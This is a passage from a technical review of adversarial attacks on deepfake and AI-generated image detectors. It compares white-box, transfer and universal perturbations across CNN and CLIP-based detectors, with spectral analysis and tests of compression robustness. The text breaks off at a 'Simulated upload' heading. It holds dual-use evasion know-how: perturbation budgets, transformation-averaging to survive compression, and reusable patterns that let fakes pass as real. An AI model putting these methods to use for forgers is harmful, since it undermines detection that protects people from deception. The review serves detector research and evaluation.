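The patch and the latent-space attack each reuse one change for every image. Gradient descent creates the patch by lowering the average logit over a separate set of 5,000 images, and the patch then works on other fakes without further computation. The latent-space attack applies to StyleGAN, a face generator with one input for broad attributes such as pose and another for small ones such as freckles. It searches for a single setting of the second input that makes the detector classify the generated faces as real. This attack has no pixel budget because it produces new faces, with no original to compare them with.

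To find out why such small changes sufficed, Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations for 2,000 StyleGAN images. They found a regular pattern aligned with the grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression uses. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that a JPEG artefact in the training data had led the detector to rely on this grid. If so, some of the extreme sensitivity is specific to this detector. But they also attacked a detector by Frank and colleagues, which relies on frequency patterns that image generators leave behind. Changing half of the pixels by one level reduced its detection rate on ProGAN images from 99% to zero.

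Like Wang and colleagues, they point out that a forger can keep trying different pictures until one passes as real. Against a detector that catches 90% of fakes, this takes about ten attempts on average.

### A source detector trained for the purpose

For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid computed the perturbations on a detector they had trained themselves. It was a ResNet-18, shallower than the target's ResNet-50. They trained it from scratch, whereas Wang and colleagues had started from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. The training set combined images generated by ProGAN with the real photographs used to train ProGAN. The paper gives the set's size as one million images in one place and two million in another, half of them real in both cases. Carlini and Farid used random crops of 224 by 224 pixels and horizontal flips in training, but not the blur and compression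 that Wang and colleagues had added.

The resulting detector was mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with the target's 0.96. The perturbations still reduced its own AUROC to 0.003 and, without any adjustment, reduced the target's to 0.22. An attacker therefore doesn't need a source detector as accurate as the target, and keeping the target's weights secret did not protect it.

The conditions of the experiment favoured transfer, however. Both detectors were ResNets that took 224 by 224 pixel inputs and were trained on ProGAN fakes and the real photographs used to train ProGAN. Carlini and Farid assume that the attacker knows the general type of detector in use, and a source model built with that knowledge will resemble the target more than an arbitrary one would. The result shows that attacks can transfer very well between deepfake detectors, but we can't tell from a single pair how common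 that is.

### One-step attacks on face images

Gandhi and Jain (2020) worked on a smaller scale, with 5,000 celebrity photographs and 5,000 face swaps, in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*. They trained two convolutional detectors, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, and attacked each one directly and with perturbations computed on the other. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 5/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack with a Euclidean measure of distortion. The table shows the share of fakes each detector still caught.

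| Detector | No attack | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, transfer | Carlini–Wagner, white-box | Carlini–Wagner, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 7.5% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, defeated both detectors, even by transfer. The Carlini–Wagner attack took about two minutes per image and was stronger than FGSM in both tests on the ResNet. The two attacks tied at 0.0% in the white-box test on the VGG, and FGSM did better only when the perturbations were transferred from the ResNet to the VGG. Gandhi and Jain suspect that the Carlini–Wagner attack had overfitted to the ResNet. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed budget and the paper doesn't report how large its perturbations were.

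Transfer was again easy because the two detectors were trained on the same images. But the study does show that attacks can transfer between architectures, since VGG and ResNet are separate families of convolutional network.

Gandhi and Jain also tried two defences on the ResNet. One, Lipschitz regularisation, adds a penalty during training when small pixel changes cause large changes in the logits. Averaged over four penalty strengths, it raised the share of fakes caught under transferred FGSM from 20.8% to 31.5%, but the detector caught at most 2.2% under the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack at any strength. The effect was also erratic, and with the heaviest penalty the detector caught only 1.9% of fakes under white-box FGSM, fewer than with no penalty.

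Their other defence, Deep Image Prior, is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. It trains a new network to reproduce the suspect image and stops early, because the network learns the image's natural content before the fine noise. In a test on 100 images, this caught 95% of the attacked fakes that had fooled the ResNet and labelled nine of ten genuine photographs correctly. But it took almost 30 minutes per image. The attacks also weren't designed to counter the restoration step, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

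### From a video frame to a face crop and back

Detectors for face swaps in video pass only the cropped face to the network, which complicates an attack. A face tracker marks the box to cut out, and the software resizes the crop to the network's input size and normalises its colour values before the network labels it. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) built an attack for this kind of pipeline in *Adversarial Deepfakes*.

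The attack runs each frame through the same steps as the detector, then backpropagates the gradient to the pixels of the original face crop. This is possible because resizing and normalising are differentiable. The attack perturbs those pixels and pastes the altered face back into its box, leaving the background unchanged. After doing this for every frame, it reassembles the video. The perturbation works as computed only if the tracker finds nearly the same box in the altered frame.

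The networks in this study have one output for each label, Z_fake and Z_real, and the attack minimises

loss = max(Z_fake − Z_real, 0)

For a network with two outputs, the difference Z_fake − Z_real is the logit z of the earlier sections. The loss is therefore the Carlini–Wagner margin loss with a threshold of 0.5 and κ = 0, and it reaches zero as soon as the label flips. The attack is PGD with early stopping and no random start. It takes up to 100 sign steps of 1/255 within a budget of 16/255.

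They tested it on two networks, Xception and the much smaller MesoNet, using fake videos from four manipulation methods in the FaceForensics++ dataset. The success rate is the share of attacked frames that the detector labels real, including any it would have mislabeled without the attack. On uncompressed frames, the reported success rate was 99.85% for Xception and 98.15% for MesoNet, an average of 99.05%.

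The attack changed the images far less than its perturbation budget allowed. On Xception, the largest change to any colour value averaged 0.004, which is one level out of 255 and the size of one attack step. The detector's classification of most frames must have flipped after a single step, so the attack was often equivalent to FGSM with a budget of 1/255. The figure agrees well with what Carlini and Farid found on a very different detector.

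Hussain and colleagues attacked a detector that examines seven consecutive face crops together and had correctly labelled 91.74% of clean fake sequences. It was harder to fool than detectors that examine single frames, but the attack still had a 100% success rate on uncompressed video, with an average largest change of about 9 levels.

They also attacked Xception and MesoNet without using their gradients. This attack estimates the gradient by repeatedly adding random noise to a frame and measuring how the detector's fake probability changes. It succeeded on 94.73% of uncompressed frames for Xception and 85.92% for MesoNet, but needed 985 queries per frame on average. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second would take almost 300,000 queries. A service could block the attack by limiting queries or hiding its scores.

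### Why compression undid the attack

When Hussain and colleagues saved the attacked videos as sequences of JPEG images, a format called MJPEG, the attack's success rate on Xception fell from 99.85% to 58.46%. On MesoNet it fell only to 92.72%.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposes that JPEG compression can remove adversarial changes because it discards detail that people barely notice. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy had already tested the idea with FGSM on an ordinary image classifier in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016). At a budget of 1/255, the attack reduced the average probability of the originally predicted label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and JPEG compression raised it to just over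 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference.

Dziugaite and colleagues also took the pixel changes that JPEG had made, shuffled them randomly across the image and added them to the attacked images. This did not restore the label, so the recovery depends on which pixels JPEG changes and in which direction. They admit they did not understand why the small perturbations disappeared.

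The attack on Xception was particularly vulnerable to JPEG compression. Its perturbations averaged one level, the size at which JPEG had helped the ordinary classifier. The loss also reached zero once the label flipped, so the attack could leave a frame barely classified as real, and a small shift in the logit would make it fake again. The results for the four manipulation methods fit this explanation. After compression, the success rate was between 43% and 53% for three of them but 95.10% for NeuralTextures, whose fakes Xception had been worst at detecting before the attack.

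Hussain and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to make the perturbations more robust. Each step averages the loss over 12 altered copies of the face: three blurred, three with added noise, three shifted in position, and three shrunk and then enlarged. The average loss reaches zero only when the detector classifies every copy as real. This pushes the perturbation further past the classification threshold and towards patterns that survive the loss of fine detail. None of the four transformations is JPEG compression, so the attack did not need a model of the video format.

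The averaged attack also made larger changes, so the improvement could come from the averaging or from the size of the changes. Comparing the attacks at equal distortion helps to separate these causes. The figures below are for Xception.

| Attack | Average largest change | Success, uncompressed | Success, MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.004 (1 level) | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| Simple | 0.008 (2 levels) | 99.85% | 74.69% |
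| Averaged over transformations | 0.008 (2 levels) | 99.91% | 84.96% |
| Averaged over transformations | 0.013 (3.3 levels) | 99.91% | 98.23% |

Doubling the size of the simple perturbation gained 16 percentage points, averaging at the same size added 10, and a further increase in size added 13. Averaging clearly helps, but most of the recovery came from larger perturbations, and even these used only about a fifth of the budget.

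The averaged attack also worked on videos compressed with H.264, a common format that compresses across frames as well as within them. At a very high compression level, it succeeded on 80.39% of frames for Xception and 90.50% for MesoNet. The detectors might have missed some of these frames after such heavy compression even without an attack.

### Transfer between competition pipelines

Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on the competition site Kaggle. It supplied more than a million training clips, and the winning teams published their detectors. Even without an attacker, the winning model was only 65.18% accurate on the hidden test set, according to Meta, Facebook's parent company.

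Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, measured how well attacks transferred between four pipelines from the top three teams. They attacked 100 fake and 100 real videos, pushing each towards the wrong label. The success rate here is the share of videos whose label flipped, out of those the target pipeline had labelled correctly.

| Pipeline | Team | Classifier | Face detector |
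|---|---|---|---|
| Selim B7 | Selim Seferbekov | EfficientNet-B7 | MTCNN |
| NTech B7 | NTechLab | EfficientNet-B7 | DSFD |
| WM Xception | WM | Xception | RetinaFace |
| WM B3 | WM | EfficientNet-B3 | RetinaFace |

The attack was the same as in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, except that it continued until the detector gave the wrong label a score above 0.99. Every white-box attack succeeded on every video. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate of the simple attack, followed by the rate for the attack that averages over shifts, rescaling and noise.

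| Source | Target: Selim B7 | Target: NTech B7 | Target: WM Xception | Target: WM B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim B7 | 100% / 100% | 59.5% / 89.0% | 57.0% / 72.5% | 38.5% / 62.0% |
| NTech B7 | 94.0% / 99.0% | 100% / 100% | 66.5% / 72.0% | 49.5% / 76.5% |
| WM Xception | 13.0% / 49.0% | 12.5% / 33.5% | 100% / 100% | 12.0% / 46.0% |
| WM B3 | 21.0% / 46.5% | 15.5% / 35.0% | 22.0% / 47.5% | 100% / 100% |

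Over the 12 pairs of different pipelines, the average success rate was 38% for the simple attack and 61% with averaging. Success depended heavily on the source pipeline. An attacker using NTechLab's would have fooled each of the others on about half of the videos or more, while one using WM's Xception would have had little success against any of the others.

Neekhara and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to differences in face cropping. Suppose two face detectors draw boxes 300 and 330 pixels wide around the same face, and both crops are resized to the same input size. The face and the perturbation on it will be about 9% smaller in the second crop. If the perturbation alternates between raising and lowering the colour values from one pixel to the next, it will be misaligned by a whole pixel after roughly ten pixels, where it will push the logit the wrong way. Resizing also blurs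 fine patterns. Shifting and rescaling the face during the attack favours perturbations that still work despite such differences.

The large improvement from averaging supports this account, but averaging also increased the distortion, which may explain part of the improvement. The average largest change rose from about 2 levels to 3.4, and it tripled for the WM Xception source. Unlike the earlier work on compression, this study makes no comparison at equal distortion.

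*Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), the journal article that combines the two studies, states that the transfer rates are for uncompressed video. These experiments tested compression and transfer to a different detector separately, but an attacker who posts a video online would usually need the perturbation to survive both at once.

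### One perturbation for every frame

An attack that optimises every frame separately takes time and expertise. Neekhara and colleagues therefore also computed universal perturbations, single patterns that work on any frame of any video. PGD looks for the best change to one image, whereas this method looks for one change δ that minimises the total loss over many images:

minimise Σₓ E_T[ L(T(x + δ), target label) ] + c‖δ‖₂

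The sum runs over frames x from 100 training videos, T is a random transformation as before, and the last term discourages large perturbations. L is low when the detector gives the label the attacker wants. They computed one pattern to make fakes pass as real and another to make real videos look fake. Each pattern is 256 by 256 pixels, and the attacker only has to stretch it to fit the face and add it.

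With a budget of 40/255, every pattern fooled its source detector on all the test videos. The patterns also transferred slightly better than the perturbations made for individual frames, averaging 68% over the 12 source-target pairs. NTechLab's pipeline was again the best source, with at least 75% on every target. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could download such a pattern and use it.

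Neekhara and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are easier to see. A budget of 40/255 is 2.5 times the limit in the frame-by-frame attacks, and if every value moves by the full budget, the PSNR is only 16 dB. They call patterns below 0.1, or about 25/255, "fairly imperceptible" and report that these still had high success rates. They base the description on example images, not a test with viewers, and it seems optimistic given that Eddoubi and colleagues declined to call their own perturbations imperceptible even at 8/255.

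### Why four pipelines cannot show what causes transfer

Neekhara and colleagues observe that perturbations transfer best between pipelines with the same architecture. This conclusion rests on the only pair with the same classifier, the two EfficientNet-B7 pipelines. That pair has the highest rates in the table, but its rates could have other explanations.

One explanation is that perturbations from both pipelines may transfer well to detectors in general. They also fooled WM's Xception on 57.0% and 66.5% of the videos, far more than perturbations from either WM pipeline did on any target. NTechLab's perturbations were also about twice as large as the others, and larger perturbations may transfer better whatever the architecture. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the perturbations from Seferbekov's pipeline were hardly larger than those from WM's Xception.

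Differing face crops don't seem to be the main obstacle to transferring perturbations between pipelines. The two WM pipelines come from the same team and use the same face detector, yet the simple attack succeeded only 12.0% of the time in one direction and 22.0% in the other. Crops may still matter, because the two pipelines have different classifiers and the rates might have been even lower if their face detectors had differed too.

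Measuring the effect of the crop requires pairs of detectors that differ only in the crop, and the same is true for the architecture, the training images and the preprocessing. Mamede and colleagues, who ran such a controlled comparison with 60 detectors in 2026, point out that the competition pipelines differed in classifier, face extraction, preprocessing and augmentation all at once.

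## Why attacks on CNN-based detectors often fail on CLIP-based ones

The transfer experiments of 2020 and 2021 used only convolutional networks. In 2024, De Rosa and colleagues extended these experiments to CLIP-based detectors. They trained all eight of their detectors on the same real and generated images, so differences between detection datasets can't explain which attacks transferred.

### Eight detectors and four attacks

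The CLIP-based detectors use a vision transformer (ViT) as their image encoder. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, here 14 or 16 pixels wide, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It then combines information from all the patches at once, whereas a CNN's first filters cover only neighbouring pixels.

| Detector | Network | Downsampling in first layer | Part trained for detection | Augmentation |
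|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-50 | Yes | Whole network | Light |
| 2 | ResNet-50 | No | Whole network | Light |
| 3 | ResNet-50 | No | Whole network | Heavy |
| 4 | ConvNeXt Tiny | No | Whole network | Heavy |
| 5 | CLIP ViT-L | Not applicable | Final layer | Light |
| 6 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g | Not applicable | Final layer | Light |
| 7 | CLIP ViT-B | Not applicable | Whole network | Light |
| 8 | CLIP ViT-B | Not applicable | Whole network | Heavy |

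Light augmentation means random compression and blur during training. Heavy augmentation adds rescaling, noise, colour changes and blanked-out squares. Detector 1 uses the design of Wang and colleagues, and detectors 5 and 6 follow Ojha and colleagues.

The test images were 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 1,000 images generated by latent diffusion models. The four attacks were PGD with a Euclidean budget; DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes the input; Hussain and colleagues' attack, which averages over transformations; and a universal attack, which adds the same perturbation to every image. The success rate covers real and generated images together. The paper doesn't say how it counts images that the detector misclassified before the attack.

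The attacks ran at two strengths, which the paper labels ε = 8 and ε = 16. For PGD, ε is the radius of the Euclidean ball around the original image, but the paper doesn't give its unit. For the other attacks, ε is a general measure of strength. The average PSNR was above 36 dB at ε = 8 and above 30 dB at ε = 16, which corresponds to root-mean-square changes of less than about 4 and 8 colour levels, respectively.

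### High white-box success, low transfer

With full access to the detectors, the three image-specific attacks succeeded on 100% of images for every detector in both families and at both strengths. The universal attack always succeeded on more than 70%.

When the source and target came from different families, the success rate stayed below 46% at the lower strength and below 64% at the higher one. De Rosa and colleagues call cross-family transfer "always very low", which seems too strong for rates of up to 46%. The figure is also hard to interpret because it pools fakes and photographs. An attack that flipped 92% of the fakes and none of the photographs would score only 46%, but it would be very useful to a forger.

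Eddoubi and colleagues found a similar gap with different detectors. They ran PGD on one source detector at a time with a budget of 16/255 and measured the relative fall in AUROC. Perturbations made against three CLIP-based detectors lowered the AUROC of two ResNet-50 detectors by at most 5.5%. Perturbations made against the two ResNets lowered the AUROC of two of the CLIP-based detectors by at most 9.9%, but that of the third by 41.4% and 35.2%. The third may have been more vulnerable to attacks from a CNN because it also uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers, which contain more fine image detail than the final layer does.

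Whether a detector is a CNN doesn't fully predict whether an attack will transfer to it. Attacks generated on the same CLIP-based source models lowered the AUROC of a ConvNeXt detector, which is also convolutional, by between 21.6% and 52.4%.

### Early downsampling inside the CNN family

De Rosa and colleagues found that attacks transferred very well among detectors 2, 3 and 4, but poorly from these three to detector 1. Detectors 1, 2 and 3 share a ResNet-50 backbone, while detector 4 has a different one. Detector 1 differs from detector 2 only because it downsamples in its first layer, so the downsampling mattered more here than the backbone.

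Downsampling discards fine detail. If a layer halves the width and height of its input, the finest pattern that the smaller grid can hold repeats every four original pixels. A perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next either averages out or turns into a different, coarser pattern. An attack on the CNN-based detector can put much of its budget into such fine patterns, most of which have little effect on the CLIP-based detector.

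Eddoubi and colleagues got a conflicting result from the same two designs, again training both on a single dataset. Perturbations made using the detector without early downsampling lowered the other's AUROC by 99.3%, and the reverse attack lowered AUROC by 93.3%. They allowed larger perturbations and used different images and a different measure of success, any of which could explain the conflict. Early downsampling evidently doesn't protect detectors in general.

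### Fake-to-real and real-to-fake attacks

De Rosa and colleagues also ran PGD at strengths from 1 to 64, testing fake-to-real and real-to-fake attacks separately. Perturbations computed on CLIP-based detectors could make CNN-based ones classify fakes as real. The CLIP-based detectors were more robust to fake-to-real attacks computed on CNNs. They were weaker against real-to-fake attacks, but only at strengths that visibly distorted the image.

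The paper says that its frequency analysis will explain this asymmetry, but it never explains how. Ojha and colleagues argue that a CNN learns a generator's traces and treats any image without them as real, which may explain the asymmetry. A perturbation that only disrupts those traces would then help a fake pass as real, even if the attacker computed it for another detector, whereas making a photograph look fake would require adding the right traces. Carlini and Farid's white-box results fit this account, since they had to change more pixels to make photographs pass as fake than to make fakes pass as real.

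The asymmetry could also come from the decision threshold. Suppose a detector gives fakes a logit of 1 and photographs a logit of −4, with the threshold at 0. Shifting each logit by 2 towards the wrong class flips every fake and no photograph, although the detector is equally sensitive in both directions. The study reports no AUROC under attack, so it can't rule this out.

The vulnerability of CLIP-based detectors to strong real-to-fake attacks is harder to explain. Willi and colleagues found that cleaner pictures tended to get higher fake scores, which would suggest that added noise makes a photograph look more real. However, they used detectors trained on other datasets, and correlations between scores and picture qualities don't establish how an adversarial perturbation will affect the scores.

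### How to compute the average spectrum

To see what pattern each attack produces, De Rosa and colleagues computed the average power spectrum of the perturbations for each detector in four steps.

1. Subtract the original image from the attacked one, which leaves the perturbation δ.
2. Apply the Fourier transform, which rewrites δ as a sum of waves of different widths and orientations.
3. Square the strength of each wave to obtain its power.
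4. Average the power over the perturbations for 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images.

For one colour channel of an image M pixels wide and N pixels high, the transform is

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ δ(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

where m and n give the pixel's position, and u and v are the numbers of cycles across the width and height. The power is |F(u, v)|². In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels has 14 cycles, and the finest possible wave, which repeats every two pixels, has 112. Plots of the spectrum usually place slow waves at the centre and fine ones towards the edges.

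Squaring has to come before averaging. Otherwise two perturbations with the same wave, but with its crests in different places, could cancel out.

The spectra for CNN-based detectors had most of their power at medium and high frequencies, spread about equally in all directions. Those for CLIP-based detectors were concentrated at medium and low frequencies and formed a cross. Detector 1 had more power at low frequencies than the other CNNs, as expected from its early downsampling. Heavy augmentation widened the range of frequencies in both families.

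### Why CNN perturbations contain finer detail

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, attribute the high frequencies in adversarial examples to the small filters in CNNs. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a few pixels must respond to a broad band of frequencies. A filter three pixels wide, for example, can't single out a wave that repeats every 40 pixels, because the wave hardly changes across it. Training then tends to give more weight to high frequencies than it would with larger filters.

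They tested this by hiding a signal that identified the correct class in the high frequencies of small photographs. A linear network with three hidden layers of small filters learned to use the signal and reached 98.5% accuracy. The same kind of network with filters as wide as the image reached only 41.0%. A network with small filters that didn't share weights across positions reached 54.7%, so the effect depends on both small filters and weight sharing.

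In one comparison, PGD perturbations for ViTs had more power at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. Smaller ViT patches shifted the power towards higher frequencies.

### Why patches produce a cross

A ViT applies the same learned weights to each patch separately. When an attack backpropagates the gradient to the pixels, the last step goes through those weights one patch at a time, so the perturbation in each patch is a mixture of the same learned patterns and stops at the patch's edge.

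Mathematically, the break is like multiplying a larger pattern by a window that equals 1 inside a square of w by w pixels and 0 outside. The strength of the window's Fourier transform is D(fₓ) · D(f_y), where fₓ and f_y are the horizontal and vertical frequencies in cycles per pixel and

D(f) = | sin(πwf) / sin(πf) |

D has a tall peak at zero frequency, falls to zero at 1/w, 2/w and so on, and has much lower peaks in between. The product is large only if at least one of the two frequencies is close to zero, so the power lies mainly along the horizontal and vertical axes. For patches 16 pixels wide, the first side peak on an axis has about 5% of the central power, and the point off the axes where two such peaks meet has only 0.2%.

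De Rosa and colleagues observed this form in their spectra, with zeros at regular intervals along both axes. The patches can also be visible in the perturbation itself. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) showed PGD perturbations for ordinary image classifiers. The ViT patterns lined up with the patch boundaries, while the ResNet patterns were less coherent.

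### What a spectrum cannot prove

A power spectrum measures how much of each wave a perturbation contains, but not where the wave's crests lie. Shifting a wave by half a cycle reverses its effect on every pixel without changing the spectrum, so two perturbations with identical spectra can push a detector in opposite directions. Similar spectra therefore do not guarantee that an attack will transfer. For example, attacks transferred poorly between Detector 1 and the CLIP-based detectors, even though the perturbations for both have relatively low frequencies.

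The dataset also affects the spectrum. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found large differences between classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on images from ImageNet, and concluded that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the distribution to both the dataset and the model. De Rosa and colleagues' detectors shared a training set, so the difference between the two families probably comes from the models, but the exact frequencies might change with other images.

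The choice of attack also matters. According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), gradient attacks on pixels tend to change high frequencies, which may make CNNs look weaker than transformers. Transformers were particularly vulnerable to shifts in the position of low-frequency waves when an attack altered the frequencies directly. Among De Rosa and colleagues' attacks, DI²-FGSM and the attack averaged over transformations produced lower-frequency changes than plain PGD.

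An attack may also have a lot of power at frequencies that don't cause the misclassification. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of different frequencies more directly in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* by removing the high frequencies from attacked images and gradually restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary CNNs first rose to around 40%, then fell to zero as finer detail returned. For ViTs, the decline began at low and medium frequencies. This supports the difference De Rosa and colleagues saw, at least for ordinary classifiers.

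*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) points out that an attacker can respond to blurring by searching for errors at low frequencies, so blurring an image does not make a CNN safe.

### The low-pass filter test

In a separate test on images without perturbations, De Rosa and colleagues removed all detail above a cutoff frequency B and measured how well detectors 3 and 8 could still tell real from fake. The CLIP-based detector performed best with B at 0.2. The CNN-based detector reached a similar level only at 0.3, so it relied heavily on frequencies between 0.2 and 0.3. If B is in cycles per pixel, which the paper doesn't state, these frequencies correspond to patterns that repeat every 3.3 to 5 pixels.

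This test is better evidence of what the detectors use than the spectra are, because it changes the input and measures the result. Both detectors' training data also included blurred images, so the filtered images were not entirely unlike those used in training. But the test covers only one pair of detectors, and it doesn't show that the CNN makes no use of frequencies below 0.2. The two detectors may use much of the same evidence and differ mainly in that one band.

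### Architecture or pretraining

All four transformers in the study had CLIP-style pretraining, and none of the four CNNs did. The gap between the families could therefore come from either the architecture or the pretraining. Testing a CNN with CLIP's pretraining would help separate the two.

Mamede and colleagues varied architecture and pretraining separately in their face detectors, none of which used CLIP, and found that shared pretraining helped attacks transfer more than a shared architecture family did. When the source and target were both CNNs or both transformers, the success rate was 3.7 percentage points higher under AutoAttack and 7.1 points higher under CW-EOT than when one was a CNN and the other a transformer. Shared pretraining raised the success rate by 9.4 and 21.3 points, respectively. Attacks from transformers to CNNs did not differ significantly from attacks in the reverse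 direction.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found almost no transfer between ViTs and ResNets, even when both were pretrained on the same 300 million images. Perturbations from one family lowered the other's accuracy by at most 2.5 points. But these perturbations could change each pixel value by only one colour level. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) suggests that perturbations need to be larger to transfer well, and reports that larger ones transferred better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs.

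Attacks also transfer unevenly between transformers. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), an attack on detectors built on pretrained transformers succeeded about 56% of the time between CLIP and Swin. Perturbations computed on another transformer, DINOv2, succeeded only 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin.

### Do the two families use complementary evidence?

De Rosa and colleagues infer that CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors rely on complementary evidence. Members of the same group had proposed this a year earlier in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, which supports it better than the spectra do. They shrank generated images to a quarter of their width and height, which removes many of the fine traces that generators leave. The AUROC of a CNN-based detector with the same design as detector 3 fell from 1.00 to between 0.42 and 0.46, while the best version of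 their CLIP-based detector stayed above 0.91.

They also passed real photographs through the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses and reconstructs images. This adds generator traces while leaving the visible content almost unchanged. The CNN's AUROC dropped to between 0.68 and 0.80, while the CLIP-based detector's stayed between 0.84 and 0.94.

Combining the two detectors should help if they use different evidence. The paper's combined detector labels an image real only if both detectors do. Its average AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the CNN alone and 0.89 for CLIP alone. On resized and compressed images, the gain over CLIP was only about 0.01, so ordinary processing removes much of the CNN's extra evidence.

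Willi and colleagues describe the two kinds of detector as complementary because they fail on different generators. Some of this difference may come from training data, since part of the comparison was between a CLIP-based detector trained on diffusion images and a CNN trained on ProGAN. When both kinds were trained on the same diffusion images, five groups of generators had the same order of difficulty for each, with GANs the hardest. This evidence is limited because some groups contained only one or two generators.

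If CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors rely on complementary evidence, combining them would make it harder to fool the result with a perturbation computed on only one family. Requiring both to label an image "real" helps only against fake-to-real attacks, since someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph needs to fool just one of them. An attacker can also include both families among the source detectors, and Eddoubi and colleagues used an ensemble attack of this kind that worked across the two families.

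## Whether perturbations survive compression, resizing and social-media upload

Images shared online have usually been altered before they reach a detector, because platforms shrink and compress them and people repost screenshots. In 2020, Hussain and colleagues found that JPEG compression removed much of the effect of their simple attack on Xception. Later studies tested newer detectors and more kinds of processing, but their results are easy to misread because processing weakens the perturbation and also makes the detector less accurate. If a fake passes as real after compression, the cause may be the attack, the compression or both.

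### What processing does to a perturbation

JPEG compression divides the strength of each pattern in an 8-by-8-pixel block by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Opening the file multiplies that number by the step size. If the step is 20, strengths of 3 and 7 both round to 0, so a perturbation that raises a pattern from 3 to 7 disappears. A perturbation that raises a pattern from 8 to 12 crosses the rounding point at 10, so the decompressed strengths are 0 and 20, and the change becomes five times as large. Fine patterns usually have the largest steps and lose the most. At low quality settings, compression also adds visible edges between blocks, as *FAIR* (2026) points out, and a detector may react to those too.

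Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If the weights along a row are a quarter, a half and a quarter, blurring completely cancels a perturbation that alternates between +4 and −4 levels from one pixel to the next, while one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 96% of its strength. Halving an image's width and height also removes the finest patterns. Doubling them barely weakens the perturbation if the detector shrinks the image again before classifying it.

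Added noise leaves the perturbation in place but covers both it and the generator's traces with random changes. Strong noise can defeat a detector without any attack. *TIGA* (2026), which compares several attacks, found that nearly every attacked image passed as real under the heaviest noise, regardless of the attack, and attributes this to the noise itself. JPEG compression instead reduced the share of PGD images that passed, to 29.43% at quality 30 out of 100.

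### Four detectors and a budget of one colour level

Mavali and colleagues attacked two CNN-based and two CLIP-based detectors in a study first posted in 2024 as *Fake It Until You Break It*. The CNN-based detectors were Grag, a ResNet-50 without downsampling in its first layer, and DRCT-ConvB. The CLIP-based detectors were UnivFD, designed by Ojha and colleagues, and DRCT-CLIP. Both DRCT detectors were trained to tell real photographs from copies reconstructed by Stable Diffusion.

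All four detectors were trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attacks used 1,000 images each from versions 1.3 and 1.4, plus 1,000 photographs that had never been JPEG-compressed, so that traces of earlier compression could not affect the result.

With full access and a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced every detector's AUROC from between 0.951 and 0.999 to 0.000. Even FGSM left an AUROC of at most 0.038. With a budget of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a quarter of one colour level, PGD left an AUROC of 0.157 for Grag, 0.030 for DRCT-ConvB, 0.007 for UnivFD and 0.003 for DRCT-CLIP.

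Saving the picture would erase changes this small. Results at these tiny budgets still help compare the detectors' sensitivity, and they suggest that Grag's heavier training augmentation made it somewhat harder to fool. The result at 1/255 matters more in practice because changes of a whole pixel level survive in a PNG file.

The basic iterative method did slightly better than PGD at the smallest budgets, probably because of the settings. PGD started each colour value at a random point in the permitted range, so a value could need to move by up to twice the budget to reach the best edge. The 40 steps, each one-thirtieth of the budget, could move it by at most 1.33 times the budget, so about a third of values could not have reached that edge.

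### How far the attacks transferred

In the transfer tests, attacks built on each detector were tested against all four. Mavali and colleagues count an attack as successful when it flips the label. The highest success rate at a perturbation limit of 8/255 was 57%, for both FGSM and the basic iterative method. They conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the detector succeeds more than half the time, which would make the detector useless.

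This seems too strong. According to the study's description, the average covers all 16 pairs of source and target detectors, including four in which the source and target are the same. If the attack always succeeded in those four white-box cases, the average over the other 12 pairs would be about 43%, which is still a serious failure rate but is below one half.

Averaged over attacks, Grag was the best source, with a success rate of 60.33%. It was also a difficult target, with a success rate of only 29.91%, while DRCT-CLIP was the easiest, at 66.75%. These averages appear to include the white-box cases.

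### Simulated upload

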